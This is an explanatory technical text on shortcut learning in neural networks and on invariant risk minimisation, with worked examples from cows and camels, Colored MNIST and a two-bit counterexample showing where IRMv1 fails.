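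If a straight boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. Among classifiers that give every example a margin of at least 1, this one has the smallest weights.

Consider cows and camels again. Let the core feature measure how clearly an animal's shape indicates the right class, and let the shortcut feature be +1 if the ground also indicates it and −1 if it does not. If the core feature is 1 for every animal, the max-margin classifier gives it a weight of 1 and ignores the ground. But real data contain hard examples, and a large group is likely to contain harder ones than a small group. Suppose the hardest animal on its usual ground has a core value of 0.2, while the hardest on unusual ground has a core value of 1. The weights $w_c$ for shape and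 $w_s$ for ground must then satisfy

$$0.2\,w_c+w_s\ge 1,\qquad w_c-w_s\ge 1.$$

With shape alone, $w_c$ must be 5. If the classifier also uses the ground, weights of 1.67 for shape and 0.67 for ground are enough, and the distance from the boundary to the nearest example rises from 0.20 to 0.56. This classifier gets every training example right. But for a new animal with a core value of 0.2 on unusual ground, the margin is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

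The theorem makes this precise. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority (the animals on unusual ground) by the core feature alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. In the example above, $r$ is 1/5. Under the paper's assumptions, the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_s\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1.$$

As the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1, so the classifier must use the shortcut. When the minority is as hard to classify as the whole data set, $r$ is 1 and the upper bound is 0. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the required weights grew with the number of examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they did not prove why this happens.

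The second reason is that training stops before it reaches the max-margin classifier. Suppose all animals have a core value of 1 and the ground matches the animal in 90% of the examples. The max-margin classifier then ignores the ground, but the first step of gradient descent still adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the shortcut's weight for every 1 it adds to the core feature's weight. Over later steps, the shortcut's relative weight falls only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

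To isolate this second effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with data in which the shortcut did not predict the label. They copied the examples where the shortcut agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying examples does not move the max-margin boundary, but networks trained on the new data relied more on the shortcut. This happened in a fully connected network trained on digits and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, so the effect extends beyond the linear classifiers in the proof.

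### Predictive and available features

A classifier can give a shortcut some weight without making mistakes, and even following the shortcut completely is not always harmful. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows this for a linear classifier with two binary features. If the core feature is always right, training with weight decay gives the shortcut a positive weight smaller than the core feature's, so the classifier makes no errors.

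If the core feature is noisy, the classifier follows whichever feature is more accurate in the training data, as the best combined rule does for the cows and camels. Following the shortcut then does harm only on new data where the shortcut is less accurate than the core feature.

Both halves of the joined images predicted the label perfectly, so a difference in accuracy can't explain why training prefers one of them. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish predictivity, the probability that a feature alone gives the right label, from availability, how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

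They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature, and combined them into inputs of 100 values, which let them set predictivity and availability separately. They made a feature more available by scaling up its contribution to the input, or less available by first passing it through random nonlinear layers. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Shortcut bias is how much more the network relies on the shortcut than that classifier does, so it excludes reliance that the data justify.

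When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. They showed this bias, for example, when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

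The small bias of linear networks is consistent with the earlier example, in which the larger of two features dominated a linear classifier. In that example, each feature predicted the class perfectly, so many boundaries separated the classes. When the classes overlap, the logistic loss has a single best linear boundary, and rescaling a feature does not change that boundary's predictions.

Hermann and colleagues then made images that contained a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape carrying one of the features. ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which often fill more of a photograph than the object does. Factors other than area also matter. Wu and colleagues' feature was a single pixel, but they chose its colour and position to make it differ strongly and consistently from the original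 images.

The same pattern appeared in Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When the researchers kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background raised accuracy on these images.

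They also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. When these networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, they are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu_i$ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For predictivities of 90% and 85%, $\mu_i$ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. It also uses an approximate kernel and assumes that examples of a class differ little from one another.

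### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions of the kernel

The assumption of little variation matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied linear networks without it in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. An eigenfunction of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a pattern of outputs that a very wide network learns at its own rate. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in pattern $i$ after time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in one pattern, it has removed only 37% of the error in a pattern with a tenth of the eigenvalue.

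Lim and colleagues model the training data as clusters, the largest of which contain the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label. If the cluster centres are about equally far from zero, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues correspond to these large clusters, so the network learns the shortcut first.

Learning the shortcut first does not by itself mean relying on it when training ends. For clusters with perpendicular centres, the size of the weight that the fully trained network gives to the direction of cluster $k$ is

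$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters, here the same for all. Take two clusters with shares of 90% and 10% whose centres are at distance 1 from zero. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91. The larger cluster therefore dominates only when examples within the clusters vary substantially. Lim and colleagues note that an assumption of small variance, as in the theorem of Hermann and colleagues, hides this effect.

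They also identify a limit of spectral decoupling. As the penalty on the outputs becomes very strong, the decision boundary of a linear network approaches the one squared-error training would produce. That boundary can still depend on the shortcut, so pursuing a large margin can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

These proofs cover linear networks and data in Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. In both, labels based on the shortcut matched the kernel's top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. However, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes a close match less surprising. They also warn that a large eigenvalue does not guarantee a large final weight, since moving a cluster's centre further out raises the eigenvalue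 but can lower the weight.

### A linear shortcut against an XOR signal

A fixed kernel leaves out the change in a network's features as it learns, which is an important part of ordinary training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) includes this change in its analysis of a small nonlinear network.

An input is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value is informative alone, so no linear rule can compute the label from them. The third value is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, called the minority. The remaining values are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers on the logistic loss, using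 new examples at every step.

An earlier proof had shown that such a network can learn XOR when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a strong enough shortcut prevents this within the same number of steps, up to a constant factor. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$ and the other settings are suitable, then with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$,

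$$\text{majority accuracy}\ge 1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{minority accuracy}\le d^{-C}.$$

As the inputs get longer, accuracy therefore approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority.

In the proof, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut also receives a constant push that is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. Its weights soon dominate the output and give the majority examples large margins. The gradients from these examples then shrink, as in gradient starvation, and the XOR weights almost stop growing. The network still misclassifies the minority examples, but there are too few of them to change the outcome.

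That last step requires $\lambda$ to shrink as $d$ grows. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the minority can eventually halt the growth of the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut gives majority examples a margin of $\gamma$ and minority examples a margin of $-\gamma$. Their effects on the shortcut's weight cancel when

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{\gamma}}=\frac{\lambda}{1+e^{-\gamma}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

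For $\lambda=0.1$, this margin is 2.2. Each minority example then has nine times the gradient of a majority example, which offsets the majority's ninefold advantage in numbers. Both groups still push the XOR weights in the same direction, so the XOR signal can keep growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that XOR overtakes the shortcut in this way covers only an idealised single neuron. In simulations of small networks, XOR also overtook the shortcut when $\lambda$ was large enough, and the networks eventually classified both groups correctly. Some neurons then responded to XOR and others to the shortcut, which the networks never completely lost. This is consistent with evidence that larger networks often represent core features even when their predictions follow a shortcut.

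Within its setting, the theorem suggests why discarding majority examples can help. The shortcut's initial growth rate is roughly proportional to $\frac{1}{2}-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the minority's share of the data, so raising that share from 10% to 40% would cut the rate to about a quarter of its original value. The theorem does not cover deeper networks, repeated passes over the same data or several competing shortcuts.

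## Colored MNIST: invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whether or not the correlations that lower it will hold elsewhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) changes the objective to take account of the environment each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) and tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label better than shape does in training but is misleading in the test.

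"Invariant Risk Minimization" opens with an example about classifying cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass varies, which is a reason not to rely on it. Developers usually lose this information when they pool and shuffle their data. The creators of MNIST, for example, mixed digits from different groups of writers so that the training and test sets would be similar.

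### A cause and an effect of the label

Example 1 in the paper reduces the problem to two features and a number $Y$ to predict:

$$X_1\leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Here $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$.

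Given $X_1$, the only unknown part of $Y$ is its noise. The difference $X_2-X_1$ equals that noise plus a second noise with variance 1, so the best estimate of $Y$'s noise is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ times the difference. Least squares, which minimises the average squared error, therefore gives

$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

| Features in the regression | Weights when $\sigma^2=10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2=20$ |
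|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same weight in both environments, but its mean squared error is 10 in the first and 20 in the second, while the regression on both features has an error below 1 in each. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives $X_1$ a weight of 1/16 and $X_2$ a weight of 15/16.

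Write $R^e(f)$ for the expected loss, or risk, of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. Arjovsky and colleagues want the predictor with the lowest risk in the worst environment it might meet:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{all}}}\ R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal E_{\text{all}}$ is much larger than the set of training environments. It includes every possible change to the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, and changes to the noise in $Y$ up to some limit. In one of these environments, $X_2$ is always a million, so the ERM predictor outputs about 940,000 regardless of $Y$. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ can both become arbitrarily large, only $\hat Y=X_1$ keeps the worst-case error finite.

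Minimising the worst loss over the training environments does not find this predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions, the predictor that minimises the worst loss is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In Example 1, minimising any such average gives $X_2$ a weight between 10/11 and 20/21. Methods that select features with the same distribution in every environment also fail, because they would reject $X_1$, whose variance differs between the two environments.

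### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced the idea of using stability across environments to find causes. If an experimenter interferes with any variables except the target $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same. If one of those causes is left out, the distribution may change.

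Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the variables. For each subset, it fits a linear regression of $Y$ and checks whether the weights and the distribution of the errors could be the same in all environments. The output is the set of variables that appear in every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

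where $S^*$ is the set of true causes and $\hat S$ is the output. The proof is short. The true set passes its own test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it passes, the output can't contain anything outside it.

In one example, the activity of gene YMR321C varied more in experiments where researchers had knocked out other genes than in ordinary observations, so the empty subset failed. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of gene YPL273W, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause. With only one environment, the empty subset always passes and the method identifies no causes.

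In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2021) calls this work a gigantic advance but lists three obstacles to using it in machine learning. First, the tests reject everything if the data fit the assumptions only approximately. Second, the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. Third, the method assumes that the observed variables are themselves the causes and effects, which is not true of pixels. Example 1 adds a further difficulty because the noise in $Y$ changes between environments, so the distribution of errors from the regression on $X_1$ changes too.

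In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists, even with two environments whose covariances are known exactly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time polynomial in the number of variables. IRM avoids searching over subsets of variables by using gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

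### The definition of an invariant predictor

IRM looks for a representation instead of a subset of variables. Let $\Phi$ be the representation and $w$ the last layer, so that the full predictor is $w\circ\Phi$, meaning $\Phi$ followed by $w$. The predictor is invariant across a set of environments if the same $w$ is optimal in each of them:

$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every environment } e.$$

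For squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), the best unrestricted last layer outputs the expected value of $Y$ given the representation. The condition then requires $\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ to be the same in all environments for any value $h$ that occurs in all of them. In Example 1, the expected value of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments. Given $X_2=21$, it is 20 in the first and about 20.5 in the second, so a representation that keeps only $X_2$ does not meet the condition.

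A representation that discards everything can also pass, since the best constant prediction in Example 1 is 0 in both environments. IRM therefore asks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total loss:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal E_{\text{tr}},$$

where $\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. This problem is hard to solve directly. Each constraint is itself an optimisation problem, and its solution changes whenever the representation does.

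### From IRM to IRMv1

The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows as $w$ gets further from optimal:

$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy, and $\lambda=0$ gives ERM. The squared distance between $w$ and the optimal last layer for environment $e$ works badly as $D$, though it is an obvious choice. One example is the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$ in Example 1 with $w=(1,0)$ and $\sigma^2=10$. The invariant solution is $c=0$, where the distance is 0. For any other $c$, the least-squares weight on $cX_2$ grows as $c$ shrinks, so the squared distance is 1.65 at $c=1$, 83 at $c=0.1$ and 8,265 at $c=0.01$. The penalty therefore rises as $c$ approaches 0 and drops to 0 only at $c=0$, which pushes training away from the invariant solution.

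Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how far $w$ is from satisfying the normal equations, the linear equations that define the least-squares solution:

$$D_{\text{lin}}=\big\lVert\,\mathbb E[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w-\mathbb E[\Phi(X^e)Y^e]\,\big\rVert^2.$$

In the same example this equals $100c^2$, which falls smoothly to 0 as $c$ does.

Dividing the representation by 100 and multiplying $w$ by 100 makes the new penalty 10,000 times smaller without changing any prediction. Fixing $w$ closes this loophole. In principle, the model can still represent the same predictors, because any change to the last layer can be made in the representation instead.

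The fixed $w$ can even be the single number 1. For linear predictors with weights $v$ and a convex, differentiable loss, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that $v$ splits into a representation and a last layer that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0\quad\text{for all } e.$$

The left side is the rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. In other words, it is the derivative of $R^e(w\cdot v)$ with respect to a multiplier $w$, taken at $w=1$. The same derivative exists for other losses and for nonlinear networks, which gives the final objective:

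$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].\qquad\text{(IRMv1)}$$

$\Phi$ is now the whole network, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on its output. The penalty is positive if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. In training, the gradient is estimated from a batch of examples, and squaring a single noisy estimate would give too large a value on average. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the gradients from two separate batches.

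### The penalty in Example 1

For a predictor $f=aX_1+bX_2$ under squared loss, the gradient in the penalty is

$$2\,\mathbb E[(f-Y)f]=2\big[\sigma^2(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2\big].$$

Take the least-squares predictor for the first environment, with $a=1/11$ and $b=10/11$. The expression in parentheses is $-10/121$, and $b^2=100/121$. The gradient is therefore

$$2\Big[-\tfrac{100}{121}+\tfrac{100}{121}\Big]=0\ \text{ for }\sigma^2=10,\qquad 2\Big[-\tfrac{200}{121}+\tfrac{100}{121}\Big]=-\tfrac{200}{121}\ \text{ for }\sigma^2=20.$$

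The negative sign means that larger outputs would reduce the loss in the second environment. The best multiplier there is about 1.022, so the penalty comes from a scale error of only about 2%. For $f=X_1$, the expression in parentheses and $b^2$ are both 0, so the gradient is 0 in both environments.

Two environments are enough to exclude $X_2$. Write $A$ for the expression in parentheses. A penalty of 0 requires

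$$10A+b^2=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 20A+b^2=0.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $A=0$, and then $b=0$. This leaves $a^2-a=0$, so $a$ is 1 or 0. The solution with $a=1$ is $\hat Y=X_1$, and the one with $a=0$ always predicts 0. Minimising the loss term selects $\hat Y=X_1$, since always predicting 0 has twice the error in each environment. A single environment would give only one equation, whose solutions form an ellipse that includes the least-squares predictor.

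This result is exact only if $\lambda$ is infinite. The total training loss is 30 for $X_1$ and about 1.9 for the ERM predictor with weights 1/16 and 15/16. The ERM predictor's total penalty is about 0.69, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 41 before $X_1$ has the lower objective. Even then the minimum has a little weight on $X_2$. If $a$ stays at 1 and $b$ rises slightly from 0, the loss falls in proportion to $b$, but the penalty grows only in proportion to $b^4$. In the sample code for a problem of this kind, Arjovsky and colleagues weight the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the loss.

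They also ran a larger version of Example 1, with ten values in each of $X_1$ and $X_2$. In some variants they added a hidden variable that influenced all the others, or mixed the features so that no single input was a cause. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the variables, including true causes.

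### The guarantee for linear data

Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it carries over to environments that the developer has not seen. Theorem 9 in the paper proves this for a linear setting:

$$Y^e=\gamma\cdot Z_1^e+\varepsilon^e,\qquad X^e=S(Z_1^e,Z_2^e).$$

$Z_1$ contains the core features, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of them and has mean 0. $Z_2$ contains the shortcut features, which can depend on $Z_1$ and $\varepsilon$ in any way, and differently in each environment. The model receives only $X$, a list of $d$ numbers that mixes $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, but there must be a linear map that recovers $Z_1$ from $X$. Unlike the main results for invariant causal prediction, the theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

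Suppose a linear representation keeps $r$ of the $d$ dimensions. If it gives an invariant predictor across the training environments, the predictor is invariant in all environments, provided that the training environments are in "linear general position". This means that there are more than

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

of them, and that for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb E[X^eX^{e\top}]x-\mathbb E[X^e\varepsilon^e]$ together span more than $d-r$ dimensions. (The statement of the theorem has "at least" this many environments, but the assumption and the supporting proof use "more than".)

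The proof is by contradiction. Let $x$ be the difference between the learned weights and the correct ones. If $x$ is not zero, invariance in training means all these vectors lie in the part of the input space that the representation discards. That part has only $d-r$ dimensions, so it can't contain these vectors, which span more than $d-r$ dimensions.

The required number of environments is large for realistic inputs. The images in Colored MNIST have 14 × 14 pixels and two colour channels, for a total of 392 values. A linear representation that kept half of these dimensions would need more than 198 environments. The environments must also differ in enough ways. In Example 1, a hundred environments that differed only in $\sigma^2$ would not be in general position for a representation with one dimension. But the calculation above excluded $X_2$ with two such environments, so the conditions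 are sufficient but not necessary.

More detailed supervision reduces the data needed. Arjovsky's thesis compares IRM with a method by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, which uses examples known to share core features, such as two photographs of one person in different light. That method needs $d+1$ matched examples, whereas IRM needs slightly more than $d$ whole environments. *GRIT* (2025) applies the same kind of supervision to Colored MNIST, with 256 pairs of images that show one digit in both colours.

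Arjovsky and colleagues did not prove such a theorem for nonlinear representations. They hoped to show that each environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, but could not state a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it usually holds. They also noted that when $w$ is restricted to linear functions, the penalty can be zero for predictors that are not invariant. They left open whether the loss term would always exclude these predictors, and later work found cases where it does not.

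### Red and green digits

Colored MNIST tests IRM on a nonlinear network. Arjovsky and colleagues gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They flipped this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then flipped a copy of the final label with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. They coloured the image red if the result was 1 and green if it was 0.

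| | Training, first | Training, second | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red images with label 1 | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digits 5–9 with label 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The label noise makes colour a better predictor than digit shape in training. When the two predict different labels, colour is right 65% of the time in the pooled training data, so the most accurate rule for those data always follows colour. That rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test environment. A rule based on shape can reach 75% accuracy in every environment.

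The table gives average accuracy over ten runs of a small fully connected network.

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour. Its training accuracy was above 85%, so the network must also have memorised some of the label noise. IRM came within about six percentage points of a network trained without colour, although the training data did not specify which feature was spurious.

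The IRM network was not perfectly invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for different environments were closer together than those for ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs, perhaps because few images produced them.

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, repeated the experiment and got similar accuracies, 14.0% for ERM and 65.6% for IRM. On grey versions of the test images, the ERM network scored 71.0% and the IRM network 66.1%. The ERM network had therefore learned to recognise the digits too, but it relied more on colour when the images were coloured.

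Ignoring colour reduces accuracy on data like the training set, as ignoring the ground did for the cows and camels. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points below ERM's, and ERM would still do better on new data with the same link between colour and label. Gu and colleagues propose a compromise method with a setting that shifts the result gradually from the most accurate predictor on the training data to the invariant one.

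Colour has no influence on the label in the usual version of Colored MNIST. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) compares this version with one in which colour directly affects the label, to a different degree in each environment. In the second version, colour carries useful information that a model should keep, even though its effect is unstable.

### Penalty weight, warm-up and label noise

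The 66.9% depended on carefully chosen settings, which Ramé and colleagues list. The penalty weight $\lambda$ was about 91,257, but it applied only after a warm-up of 190 of the 501 epochs (passes through the training data). During the warm-up the weight was low, so the network trained almost as it would under ERM. A warm-up is useful because a network that ignores its input can have a penalty of zero, as the constant prediction did in Example 1. If the penalty were large from the start, training would tend to stay at such a solution.

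The length of the warm-up is hard to choose. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) tested nine methods that add a penalty to ordinary training. All nine failed when they started from a random network. Pretraining the network with ERM helped, but too much pretraining could lower test performance by more than 20%.

Arjovsky and colleagues found the settings for IRM by a random search over 50 trials. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky's team kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest, but chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. The comparison therefore favours IRM, and a developer without data from the test environment could not select a network this way. When *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) selected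 models without the test environment, IRM scored 23.1% on the reversed colours and ERM scored 10.0%, though IRM's results varied widely between runs. The original experiment is good evidence that IRMv1 can find a nearly invariant network, but it does not show that a developer would recognise that network among the other candidates.

The 25% label noise is also essential to the result. Ramé and colleagues removed it and kept the other settings, so that the digit alone determined the label. ERM then scored 91.8% in the test environment and IRM only 82.2%.

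### The authors' reservations

The paper ends with a dialogue in which two students, Eric and Irma, discuss when ordinary training (ERM) is good enough. Eric argues that most image classification predicts labels that people assigned by looking at the image. If annotators label the same way everywhere, the probability of a label given the full image is the same in every environment. Irma concludes that ERM then has a good chance of succeeding.

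This applies to the cow on the beach, the example that opens the paper. As Arjovsky explains in his thesis, the link between grass and cows varies, but the image also contains the cow, and annotators label it "cow" whatever the background. A representation that keeps the whole image therefore already satisfies the definition of invariance, so IRM does not require the network to discard the background. ERM would also learn the right rule given unlimited data, a large enough network and environments that contain the same kinds of image. If a real network relies on grass, at least one of these conditions must not hold, and Arjovsky writes that IRM would need several improvements to help.

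Invariance is most clearly needed when the label does not come from the input. Irma's example is an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy. The probability of disease for the same image could then differ between hospitals, as it probably did in the pneumonia study.

The students see a possible role for IRM when data are scarce. In one of their examples, predicting $Y$ from its cause requires weights of about a million, while predicting it from its effect requires tiny ones. When there are more inputs than examples, many predictors fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent tends to find the one with the smallest weights, which uses the effect. IRM could reject that solution by comparing environments, because the weight on the effect differs between them.

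A model that is too simple causes the opposite problem. Suppose $Y=X^2$, where $X$ is normally distributed around 0 with a different variance in each environment. $X$ is the only cause of $Y$ and determines it exactly, yet the only invariant linear rule gives $X$ a weight of zero. In such cases, Eric would use cross-validation to reduce the penalty's weight and "fall back to good old ERM".

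## Where invariant risk minimisation fails

IRM requires the whole last layer to be optimal in every environment. IRMv1, the practical version, tests only whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues showed that a predictor trained with this weaker test can rely on the shortcut feature even more than one trained with ERM. Their counterexample is a simplified Colored MNIST in which each image is two bits.

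### Colored MNIST in two bits

The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit $X_1$ stands for the digit's shape and differs from the label with probability $\alpha$. The bit $X_2$ stands for its colour and differs from the label with probability $\beta$. Each environment is a pair $(\alpha,\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the same in all environments and $\beta$ varies. The loss is half the squared error, so a predictor that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5.

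The pairs (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) correspond to the training environments of the original experiment, and (0.25, 0.9) to its test environment. "Scalar IRM" in the table is IRMv1 with an infinitely strong penalty. The table omits inputs where shape indicates −1, because reversing both bits only reverses the sign of the output.

| Training on (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) | Output when both bits are +1 | Output when shape is +1 and colour is −1 | Test loss |
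|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.985 |
| IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

As in the original experiment, ERM follows colour when the bits disagree, while IRM and scalar IRM ignore colour. Kamath and colleagues then reduced the label noise to 10%, which makes shape the better cue. They tested on (0.1, 0.9).

| Training on (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25) | Output when both bits are +1 | Output when shape is +1 and colour is −1 | Test loss |
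|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.38 |

Scalar IRM now depends on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. However, all three predictors' outputs have the same sign as the shape bit for every input, so each predictor is still 90% accurate in the test environment. The failure matters to someone who uses the output as a measure of confidence, but comparing accuracies would not reveal it.

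### Why a zero gradient does not imply invariance

For squared loss, a predictor $f$ is invariant if, whenever it outputs some value $v$, the average label is also $v$, in every environment. The gradient in IRMv1 is zero under a much weaker condition:

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(X)-Y)\,f(X)\big]=0.$$

This is a single average over all inputs, so errors on some inputs can cancel errors on others. The next table compares scalar IRM's outputs with the average label in each training environment.

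| | Output | Average label when β = 0.2 | Average label when β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Shape +1, colour −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The output is slightly too high when the bits agree and much too low when they disagree. But the bits agree more often, and the average gives more weight to large outputs, so the two contributions cancel both when $\beta=0.2$ and when $\beta=0.25$. When $\beta=0.2$, they are about $0.74\times0.956\times0.010$ and $-0.26\times0.294\times0.090$.

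Kamath and colleagues credit Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, with a short derivation of when this happens. Let $f=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b=1-2\beta$. The gradient condition becomes

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2ab=w_1a+w_2b.$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves $2aw_1w_2=w_2$. Either $w_2=0$, which means that the predictor ignores colour, or

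$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

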